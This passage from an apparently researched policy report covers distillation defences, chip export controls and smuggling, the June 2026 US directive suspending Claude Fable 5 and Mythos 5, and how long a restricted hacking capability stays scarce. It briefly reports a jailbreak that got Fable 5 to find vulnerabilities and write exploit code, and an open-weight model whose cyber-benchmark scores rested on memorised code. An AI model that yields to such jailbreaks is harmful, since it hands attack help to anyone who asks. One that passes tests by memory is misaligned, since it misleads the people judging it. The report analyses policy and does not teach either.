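Anthropic's fallback for suspected copying of Fable 5 is more open, because Anthropic tells the user that an older model has answered. A distiller can use the notice to discard those answers but still doesn't get Fable's, and an honest customer knows the reply came from an older model.

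### Defences for a restricted tier

Most of these defences are a poor fit for a restricted tier. Its customers need full-quality answers, since a subtly wrong patch could leave a hospital or power company open to attack. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* found that even the mildest version of antidistillation sampling it tested lowered the teacher's score by a tenth. Shared seeds offer no protection against an insider who collects answers through one account. They could also hurt an approved organisation whose staff examine the same code from separate accounts, hoping one attempt will find a flaw the others miss.

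Z.ai's failed attempt to use Fable 5 as a hacking teacher suggests that subject filters have a better record. But they can protect only the public version of the model, because the restricted tier exists to give approved users the answers that the filters block.

Approved customers lose little if the developer hides the raw reasoning and the token probabilities, provided that the answer still explains the flaw and the fix. A developer could also give each organisation's text its own watermark. If a suspicious open-weight model appeared, testing it against 200 organisations' keys at the four-standard-deviation threshold would give about a 0.6% chance of wrongly implicating any of them. Watermarks might deter an organisation from training on the outputs and could help trace a leak. They would work less well on short outputs and code, which make up much of what these customers want.

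Behavioural detection should work much better for a restricted model than for a public service. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of customers would flag about two of 200 organisations, and the developer could call both before restricting anything. Asking a customer about an unusually large code scan would also be safer than secretly making the scan worse.

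## What do chip export controls teach about leakage?

The United States has been trying since 2022 to keep advanced AI chips out of China. That effort shows how restrictions leak when buyers have money and willing middlemen, and what restrictions can still achieve despite the leaks. In June 2026 the government also used export controls to restrict two AI models directly.

### The rules since 2022

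The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. In October 2022 it restricted exports of chips above certain performance limits, and it tightened those limits a year later. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed a weaker chip called the H20 to comply. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, when BIS restricted those too, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The United States lifted that restriction in July 2025, but China then limited H20 imports. By March 2026 Nvidia was starting to make a stronger chip, the H200, for Chinese customers, according to Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026).

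The AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, never took effect. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally withdrew most of the rule, including the category for model weights, in a new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

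The November rule also requires licences to send the most advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. BIS chose these countries because chips sent there might be passed on to China. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says the rule followed reporting that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling.

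### How many chips got through

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave an early estimate of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS simulated two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies outside China, buy chips in bulk and ship some of them to China. The range is wide because CNAS had to infer the number of front companies and the size of their orders from a few reported cases.

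In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a newer estimate of chip smuggling, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in total by the end of 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. H100-equivalents measure computing power, so a chip faster than Nvidia's H100 counts as more than one.

Epoch AI reached this figure by two methods. It added up public allegations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and corrected for false allegations and undetected smuggling. In simplified form,

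smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China / share of smuggling detected

The last term, the detection rate, affects the first method's estimate most. Epoch AI considered rates from 10% to 80%, and the estimate varies eightfold across that range. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by their typical yearly sales, then added an allowance for deals that bypass those sellers. The median estimates were 530,000 for the first method and 700,000 for the second.

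Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 89% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Neither has been through a trial. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Megaspeed figure is based on the missing 50,000, some of which may never have reached China.

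Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent of the CNAS estimate. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method for counting sales.

Customs records provide a better cross-check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. That $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price in the Super Micro case. Customs mismatches can have innocent causes, but a figure of that size for one country is consistent with a total in the hundreds of thousands of diverted chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced diverted chips in six months of government records and concluded that its count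 almost certainly understated the total.

### Front companies and replica servers

American prosecutions show how the smuggling works. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, describes cases against eleven people, two of whom have pleaded guilty. In each case, a front company, such as Janford Realtor of Tampa, Florida, legally bought the hardware from an American supplier. The paperwork named a buyer who never took delivery, and a broker in South-East Asia sent the shipment to China.

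The largest case involves $2.5 billion worth of servers. In March 2026 the authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and two colleagues. Prosecutors say they used false documents to divert the servers through Taiwan and South-East Asia (BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*). On December 8 the Justice Department added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Sam Shao, to the indictment. It alleges that he used his own companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China, some with military ties. Replica servers stood in during American inspections after the real ones had left for China (The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026)).

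These are still allegations, and Liaw is awaiting trial. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates treated the Super Micro and Megaspeed chips as separate, but PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that Shao, according to the new indictment, worked on Megaspeed's behalf. If some servers belong to both cases, Epoch AI counted them twice.

Enforcement of chip export controls has had little funding compared with smuggling profits. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all export controls. An AI developer can monitor a restricted model more closely than an inspector can monitor chips, because every request passes through the developer's systems, while the inspector may see a server only once. But neither can easily tell whether the named customer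 is the real one.

### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). They planned to train models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the finished models home. Their company had signed an earlier rental through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore increased its scrutiny, the Malaysian operator asked the company to register in Malaysia instead, Tom's Hardware reported.

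This arrangement was generally legal, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves it out. Even perfect enforcement at the border would not have stopped it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argued that the American government couldn't know how Chinese companies were using chips unless it required customer checks like those at banks.

BIS said its new rule was meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the controls on chip shipments (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each. Data centres that already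 exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule has gaps. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that the rule exempts some commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use. The rule adds together the chips in data centres that are networked to work as one, so a company may be free to rent smaller amounts from several unconnected ones. It also depends on the supplier knowing who the customers are.

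The threshold is also far too high to prevent distillation by itself. At the rate Muennighoff and colleagues recorded, a company renting 760 H100s could fine-tune a model on a million examples in about nine hours. The rule matters much more for training a large base model or for long runs of reinforcement learning.

### What the controls achieved

The controls seem to have left China with much less computing power than it would have had without them. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production. At the median estimate, smuggling raised that by 55%, to almost 1.9 million, which was still less than a tenth of the world's total. If the highest estimate is right, smuggling more than doubled the 1.2 million, and the case for the controls looks much weaker.

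Evidence on whether the controls made chips more expensive in China is mixed. Some smugglers charged large markups. In one case in Epoch AI's list, chips that cost about $50 million from the manufacturer sold for $103 million, and in another, $180 million worth sold for $230 million. But CNAS cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. If chips had been very scarce, rents should have been higher. Perhaps many data centres had chips that nobody was using well, while the leading laboratories still lacked the large clusters they needed.

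Critics of the controls argue that they encourage China to build its own chips, which would eventually make the controls useless. China's decision to limit H20 imports after Washington allowed them fits this argument, because Chinese companies had been buying those chips in large numbers. But substitution has been slow so far. Of the 22 notable models that CNAS identified as developed entirely in China by early 2025, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. Huawei's unreliable software was one obstacle. China also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls can be blamed only for speeding up that effort.

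Scarcity may also have encouraged Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. Moonshot estimates that Kimi K3 gets about 2.5 times as much ability from its computing power as Kimi K2, which, if correct, would be equivalent to a great many smuggled chips. But American developers also have good reason to save computing power, and nobody has measured how much of this work Moonshot would have done without the shortage.

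The controls probably slowed China's developers without stopping them. A restriction can be worthwhile even if it leaks badly, as long as what gets through is small compared with what the restricted party needs.

### A smuggled chip and a copied capability

That condition is harder to meet for a model's capability than for chips. Each smuggled chip adds only its own computing power, so a laboratory that needs 10,000 chips has to smuggle 10,000. A student model can be copied at almost no cost, and if its developer publishes the weights, anyone can download it.

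Suppose smugglers make ten equal shipments and the authorities stop each with a probability of 90%. On average, a tenth of the chips arrive, and the controls have worked well. Now suppose ten companies each try to distil a restricted skill and the developer stops each attempt with the same probability. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

If one company in ten succeeds in copying a restricted model's capability and publishes the weights of its own model, the other nine failures hardly matter. The useful measure for chip controls is the share of chips that get through, but for a capability that ends up in an open-weight model, it is the time until the first company succeeds.

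The contrast is less sharp in practice. Distillation usually transfers only part of a capability, and copying a broad one takes many exchanges, so a developer that blocks most of those exchanges can still reduce what the student model learns. The student model also falls behind as better models appear, just as a chip falls behind newer chips. One attacker can run a copied model on a few chips, but a company serving millions of customers needs thousands.

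Chip controls and limits on distillation can therefore reinforce each other. In the Qwen3 experiment, training with a teacher model took about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning and gave a better result. Restricting only chips makes distillation more attractive, while a company that loses only its access to a teacher can compensate by using more computing power.

Anthropic uses a version of this argument. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company urged Washington to tighten chip controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation. Anthropic competes with those rivals, so its support for the policy is unsurprising, but its motives don't affect whether the reasoning is sound. That depends on the stage of development. Chip controls can make it harder for a laboratory to train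 its next base model, but they can do little to stop one that already has a strong base model from fine-tuning it on a small set of stolen answers.

### The June 2026 directive

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to immediately suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It did not affect Anthropic's other models.

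The reason was a possible jailbreak, not distillation. Amazon researchers had reported that they could bypass Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, says NSA reviewers had also raised concerns.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, Americans included, because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). The company also disputed the reason for the order. In its tests, weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, attackers could get the same help from other models even with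 Fable 5 shut off. The government has not published its evidence, so this claim rests on the word of Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted. More than 100 security researchers also objected that the ban was hindering legitimate defensive work.

On June 26 Commerce allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the order, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it blocked more harmless programming requests too. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models for testing and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments or circumstances changed.

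The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The action relied partly on the old "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. A company can follow this rule in a laboratory with 50 engineers whose passports it has checked, but the rule is much harder to apply to an online service.

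Anthropic may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these proves citizenship. Neither does a driving licence, which many people use as photo ID. Citizenship is even harder to check when the customer is a business. If an American bank builds Fable 5 into an internal tool, its foreign employees can send requests without opening an account with Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to trace every tool that called the model and find out who could use it.

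Nationality is also a poor guide to risk. The order excluded a British engineer protecting a hospital but would have allowed access to an American who resold it to an attacker. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) cites the New York Times' description of the order as "unusually expansive" because it could reach Anthropic's staff in allied countries such as Canada and Britain.

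The partial return of Mythos 5 suggests that approving access by organisation is more workable. The government and Anthropic were able to agree on a list of approved organisations within two weeks because Mythos 5 had few customers and Anthropic already knew them. This approach still has the insider risks of any restricted tier, but the developer can enforce it. For a public model, the order could only work by shutting the model off for everyone, and it deprived defenders of both models while it was in force.

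Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 on the day the order arrived, whereas BIS can't recall a smuggled chip. But the cutoff didn't affect answers that people had already saved. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the dispute but said it showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox.

### Whether existing law covers distillation

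American export law has no clear rule against distillation. In *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Kevin Wolf, another former head of export administration, says, "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model". On this view, a Chinese company can send Claude a million questions and collect the answers without any controlled item leaving the country.

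The June directive is hard to reconcile with that view, because it used export controls to stop foreigners from querying a model. Lutnick's withdrawal letter said a licence was no longer required for the export or deemed export of the two models, which implies that Commerce had treated access to them as a kind of export. Anthropic obeyed without going to court, so no judge decided whether Commerce was right. If it was, Commerce could perhaps forbid a Chinese company to query a named model, but that rule about access would not settle whether saved answers are controlled or what happens when someone buys them from a third party.

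The Diffusion Rule's model-weight category would not have settled this either, because a student trained on a model's answers has its own weights, and the teacher's weights never leave the developer's servers. BIS has since withdrawn the category, so even the teacher's weights have less explicit protection than the rule would have given them.

Other laws may apply to how companies get the answers. Using a stolen card to open an account is fraud, and distilling a model can break the developer's terms of service. But a Chinese laboratory behind several layers of resellers is hard to sue. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that the government could use existing law to stop American firms from selling training data to Chinese laboratories. Those sellers are easier to reach, but stopping them would not prevent a laboratory from collecting data directly from Claude.

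### Proposed sanctions

The sanction American officials and commentators discuss most is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy controlled American goods. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Commerce had listed no company for distillation by mid-October and that the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on the practice.

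Congress has several proposals before it:

- The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (House bill 8283) is aimed at distillation by foreign companies. It was still waiting to pass in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to adopt it and Commerce to put the accused laboratories on the Entity List.
- Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, have proposed sanctions for distillation.
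- The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology through the cloud, if that use could seriously threaten national security. It was in committee in June. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, presents it as an answer to Alibaba's alleged distillation.
- A bipartisan bill reported in October would have the federal standards agency NIST develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

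In August, two senators also introduced a package of four bills to tighten export controls, track China's AI capabilities and protect American technology from espionage, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). None of these measures appears to have become law by early December.

Sanctions would work best against a company with a lot to lose. Alibaba sells cloud services and goods around the world, so losing American suppliers could cost it far more than Claude's answers are worth. A small laboratory that already rents its chips through a subsidiary would have less to fear, and the smuggling cases show that a new front company can easily replace a blacklisted one. The government would also have to prove who was behind the accounts, and relays make that difficult.

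Even a well-aimed sanction comes after the copying. It could discourage the next campaign and make it harder for the company to train larger models, but it couldn't withdraw weights the company had already published.

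## How long does a restricted capability stay scarce?

Once someone publishes an open-weight model that matches a restricted one, closing accounts or imposing sanctions cannot make the capability scarce again. In 2026 measurements, the best open-weight models were two to seven months behind the best closed ones. The figures vary because researchers test different abilities and measure the delay from different dates, and none of the figures measures how much of the delay comes from restricting access.

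### How researchers measure lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as each major open-weight model and when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. The model scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a measure of general ability, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before that release.

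By December 3 the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. No better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown by one day every day. If t is the current date and C is the date on which a closed model first reached the best open-weight score, the lag is

L = t − C

and it keeps rising until a better open-weight model moves C forward. Suppose a new open-weight leader appears every four months and is always two months behind on its release day. The lag climbs from two months to six before each new release, and its average is four months. A release-day figure of two months and an average of four can therefore describe the same history.

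This method can measure a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the same index, and no open-weight model has reached that level, so the wait for one isn't counted yet. After a sudden jump by closed models, the measured lag can therefore stay short while the wait for an open-weight model with the new ability grows.

Test scores are also uncertain, and a small error in a score can change the estimated lag by months. Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026, and scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score by November, five months earlier. But Epoch AI's uncertainty range for K2.6 ran from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had passed the lower end eight months before K2.6 came out, and the leading public models had not yet reached the upper end. Some of this uncertainty probably affects every model's score in the same direction,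 so the lag is less uncertain than this range suggests. Averaging the lag over several models also reduces the uncertainty.

### General ability and hacking

On general ability, Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Its estimate from October 2025 was three months. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) arrived at a similar figure from data collected by METR, a research group that measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a person. Closed models handled tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones did, and the length they could handle doubled every 5.5 months. The lag is the time closed models need to grow by that ratio:

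5.5 × log₂ 1.74 = 4.4 months

Open-weight models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, they would catch up in about 11 months, but Mozilla notes that the gap resets with each release cycle.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) explain these cycles. A leading laboratory finds a new method and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. The paper divides the history of language models into eras of scaling, reasoning and agents, and finds that the time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. Three eras are too few to show that the halving will continue.

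AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. Models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind in AISI's internal tests. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry identifies Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on the hacking version of Epoch AI's index.

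Epoch AI's hacking result may be closer to AISI's than it looks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe it as comparing today's best open-weight model with the top closed models of six to seven months ago. Taken literally, those months count back from October, about seven weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Measured from the release date, the lag would be roughly four and a half to five and a half months, which is within AISI's range.

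| Source | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of leading models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on December 3 |
| AISI, earlier internal tests | Hacking | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
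| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

### Why the figures differ

The measured lag can change by months depending on the task, even when the same institute tests the same model. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or reverse-engineering a program, and it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran it on the simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, where it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of what it's doing in a long task.

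Token budgets matter most on long tasks. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so a test with a small enough budget might have found no gap between them. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run on the network. It allowed 2.5 million per attempt on the short tasks, and raising this limit to 50 million on a larger set of tasks did not change which closed models matched the open ones.

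Comparing models at equal token budgets may also understate what an attacker could do with an open-weight model. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run therefore costs as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs. The extra attempts would help only if DeepSeek's model sometimes succeeded.

A developer can also train for well-known tests, which makes its model look closer to the leaders than it is. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model with Mythos Preview on two programming tests. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Mythos Preview 89.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which is public. They scored 41.7% and 80.1% on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. PortBench asks a model to rewrite a whole tool in another programming language, so the gap may be wider because the test is harder. But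 Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The estimated lag also depends on which models a researcher includes. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 175 days behind at release, compared with 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. He compares them only with closed models that the public can use, which leaves out Mythos Preview. Epoch AI compared countries instead and found Chinese models seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This gap is longer than the open-weight lag partly because some of the leading open-weight models in the earlier years, such as Meta's Llama, were American.

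### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released on June 16. It found that the model's general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and that its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released a little over four months earlier.

To make these comparisons, CAISI combined many tests into one scale with a method from psychology called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

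P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, so it can compare models that were not tested on exactly the same tasks. Because each model gets only one score for hacking, a model that is good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them can score the same as one that is average at both.

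GLM-5.2 scored far below the restricted Mythos Preview on individual tests. It scored 21.4% to Mythos Preview's 57.2% on ExploitBench, which tests writing Chrome exploits, and 39.3% to 65.6% on a set of difficult hacking puzzles. Cyber Security News' *China's New Zhipu AI Reportedly Matches Claude Mythos in Vulnerability Detection* reported that GLM-5.2 equalled Mythos at some tasks, mainly detecting flaws. Even if it did, CAISI's figures show that it was far behind Mythos at exploiting them.

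GLM-5.3 was much stronger. Z.ai announced it in August and reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known vulnerabilities. Axios reported that this put it ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives Mythos 5's score as 83.8%. Z.ai reported 54.4% on ExploitBench, behind both Fable 5 and Sol.

The CyberGym result does not show that GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best closed models. On Epoch AI's broader index, GLM-5.3 still lagged, scoring level with models from before Fable 5's release in June. Its 0.7-point lead over Mythos 5 on CyberGym is small, and two models that both score about 84% may differ more on harder tasks. CyberGym also uses known vulnerabilities, which a model may have seen in training.

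The security company Irregular found signs of a related problem when it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code the model remembered contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot a planted flaw by noticing what has changed, but this wouldn't help it find a flaw that had always been there. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memory may raise the scores of both open and closed models.

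The ExploitBench claim has better support. Z.ai's figure is about two and a half times what CAISI measured for GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* describes another experiment, in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each. It started from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users.

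GLM-5.3 did better on long attacks than earlier open-weight models but was not reliable. It completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once each. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) calls this the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, but adds that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models. Irregular first saw similar progress in a closed model, GPT-5.2, in December 2025, more than eight months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

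### When the clock starts

Most measures of lag start when a closed model goes on public sale. A restricted model may never go on public sale, and its developer has it well before announcing it. Depending on the starting date, the time until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, around August 28, could be any of these:

| Clock starts | Days until GLM-5.3's weights |
|---|---|
| February 24: Anthropic first releases Mythos Preview internally | about 185 |
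| April 7: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | about 143 |
| June 9: Fable 5 goes on public sale | about 80 |

For defenders, the right starting date is usually the day they got access. Glasswing's launch partners could start work around April 7, but the organisations that joined on June 2 had about 87 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. The date the developer released the model to its own staff matters more for measuring how long the capability existed before it spread. Even that date may be too late, since an unfinished version of a model can have much of the ability before staff get access.

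Fable 5's public release date is a poor starting point for measuring how long hacking ability stays scarce, because Anthropic's filters withheld that ability from the public. It works better for general coding, which anyone could use or distil from June 9.

The capability that other models have to match can also change. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. The version AISI first tested, in April, had completed the 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts. The newer one completed it in six, and in three of ten attempts also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, that no model had completed before. An open-weight model that completed the first network in four of ten attempts would have matched the April version but not the May one.

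### Catching up with Mythos Preview

OpenAI nearly matched Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which it released to the public on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview. With ten attempts each, that difference means little. But in CAISI's results on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, well short of Mythos Preview's 57.2%.

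No open-weight model has yet matched Mythos Preview in published results from an independent tester that ran both models. The closest results are these:

| Test | Restricted model's result | Closest open-weight result | Weights public | Days after April 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Mythos Preview, 57.2% | GLM-5.3, 54.4% (Z.ai's figure); not matched | About August 28 | About 143 |
| CAISI's hacking puzzles | Mythos Preview, 65.6% | GLM-5.2, 39.3%; not matched | June 16 | 70 |
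| AISI's 32-step network | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | Kimi K3, 1 of 10; not matched | July 27 | 111 |
| AISI's Cooling Tower network | Mythos Preview (May version), 3 of 10 | None reported | – | – |
| CyberGym | Mythos 5, 83.8% | GLM-5.3, 84.5% (Z.ai's figure); matched | About August 28 | About 143 |
| Three newer AISI networks | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, comparable; matched | November 4 | 211 |

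Both matches are with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. They are good indirect evidence about Mythos Preview, since its successor is unlikely to be worse at hacking. The result on the three newer networks is the stronger evidence, because an independent institute tested both models on long attacks against better-defended systems. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 148 days after Mythos 5, and AISI concluded that the lag it measured in July had broadly held.

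The ExploitBench scores come from different testers, and a change in the software around a model can easily shift its score by more than the three points between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3, and *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that it came close to the restricted model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which describes those tests, says that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic has an interest in showing that its early warning was right, but it also sells access to a rival model, so it has reason not to overstate GLM-5.3's abilities.

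Lambert (2026) goes further in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saying that GLM-5.3 crosses the Mythos threshold "by all measures". The results don't quite support that, since its ExploitBench score is slightly lower than Mythos Preview's and it completed fewer than a quarter of Irregular's long scenarios. Most of Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits appears to have reached an open-weight model by late August, and its ability to carry out long attacks had probably done so by November 4. On these dates, the capabilities stayed scarce for roughly five to seven months after the announcement, or six to eight after the first internal release. Anthropic's June forecast that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months looks slightly slow for the first of them.

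### The earliest route

A capability can spread because another developer produces it independently, because someone distils it, or because the model itself leaks through stolen weights or misused access. Whichever happens first ends the scarcity. If the three dates are T₁, T₂ and T₃, the capability stays scarce until

T = min(T₁, T₂, T₃)

Suppose other developers would need eight months to develop a restricted capability independently or six months to distill it, and the model would leak after ten months. The capability would stay scarce for six months. Preventing distillation entirely would extend this to eight months, and also preventing leaks would add nothing. If independent development took only five months, neither protection would make any difference.

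Nobody knows these dates in advance, so it is more realistic to use probabilities. Suppose that within six months there is a 40% chance of independent development, a 30% chance of successful distillation and a 10% chance of a leak. If the three are independent, the chance that the capability is still scarce after six months is

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 38%

Eliminating distillation would raise the chance that the capability stays scarce to 54%, while eliminating leaks would raise it only to 42%. A developer gains most by blocking the route most likely to succeed soon. Here that route is independent development, which the developer can't block.

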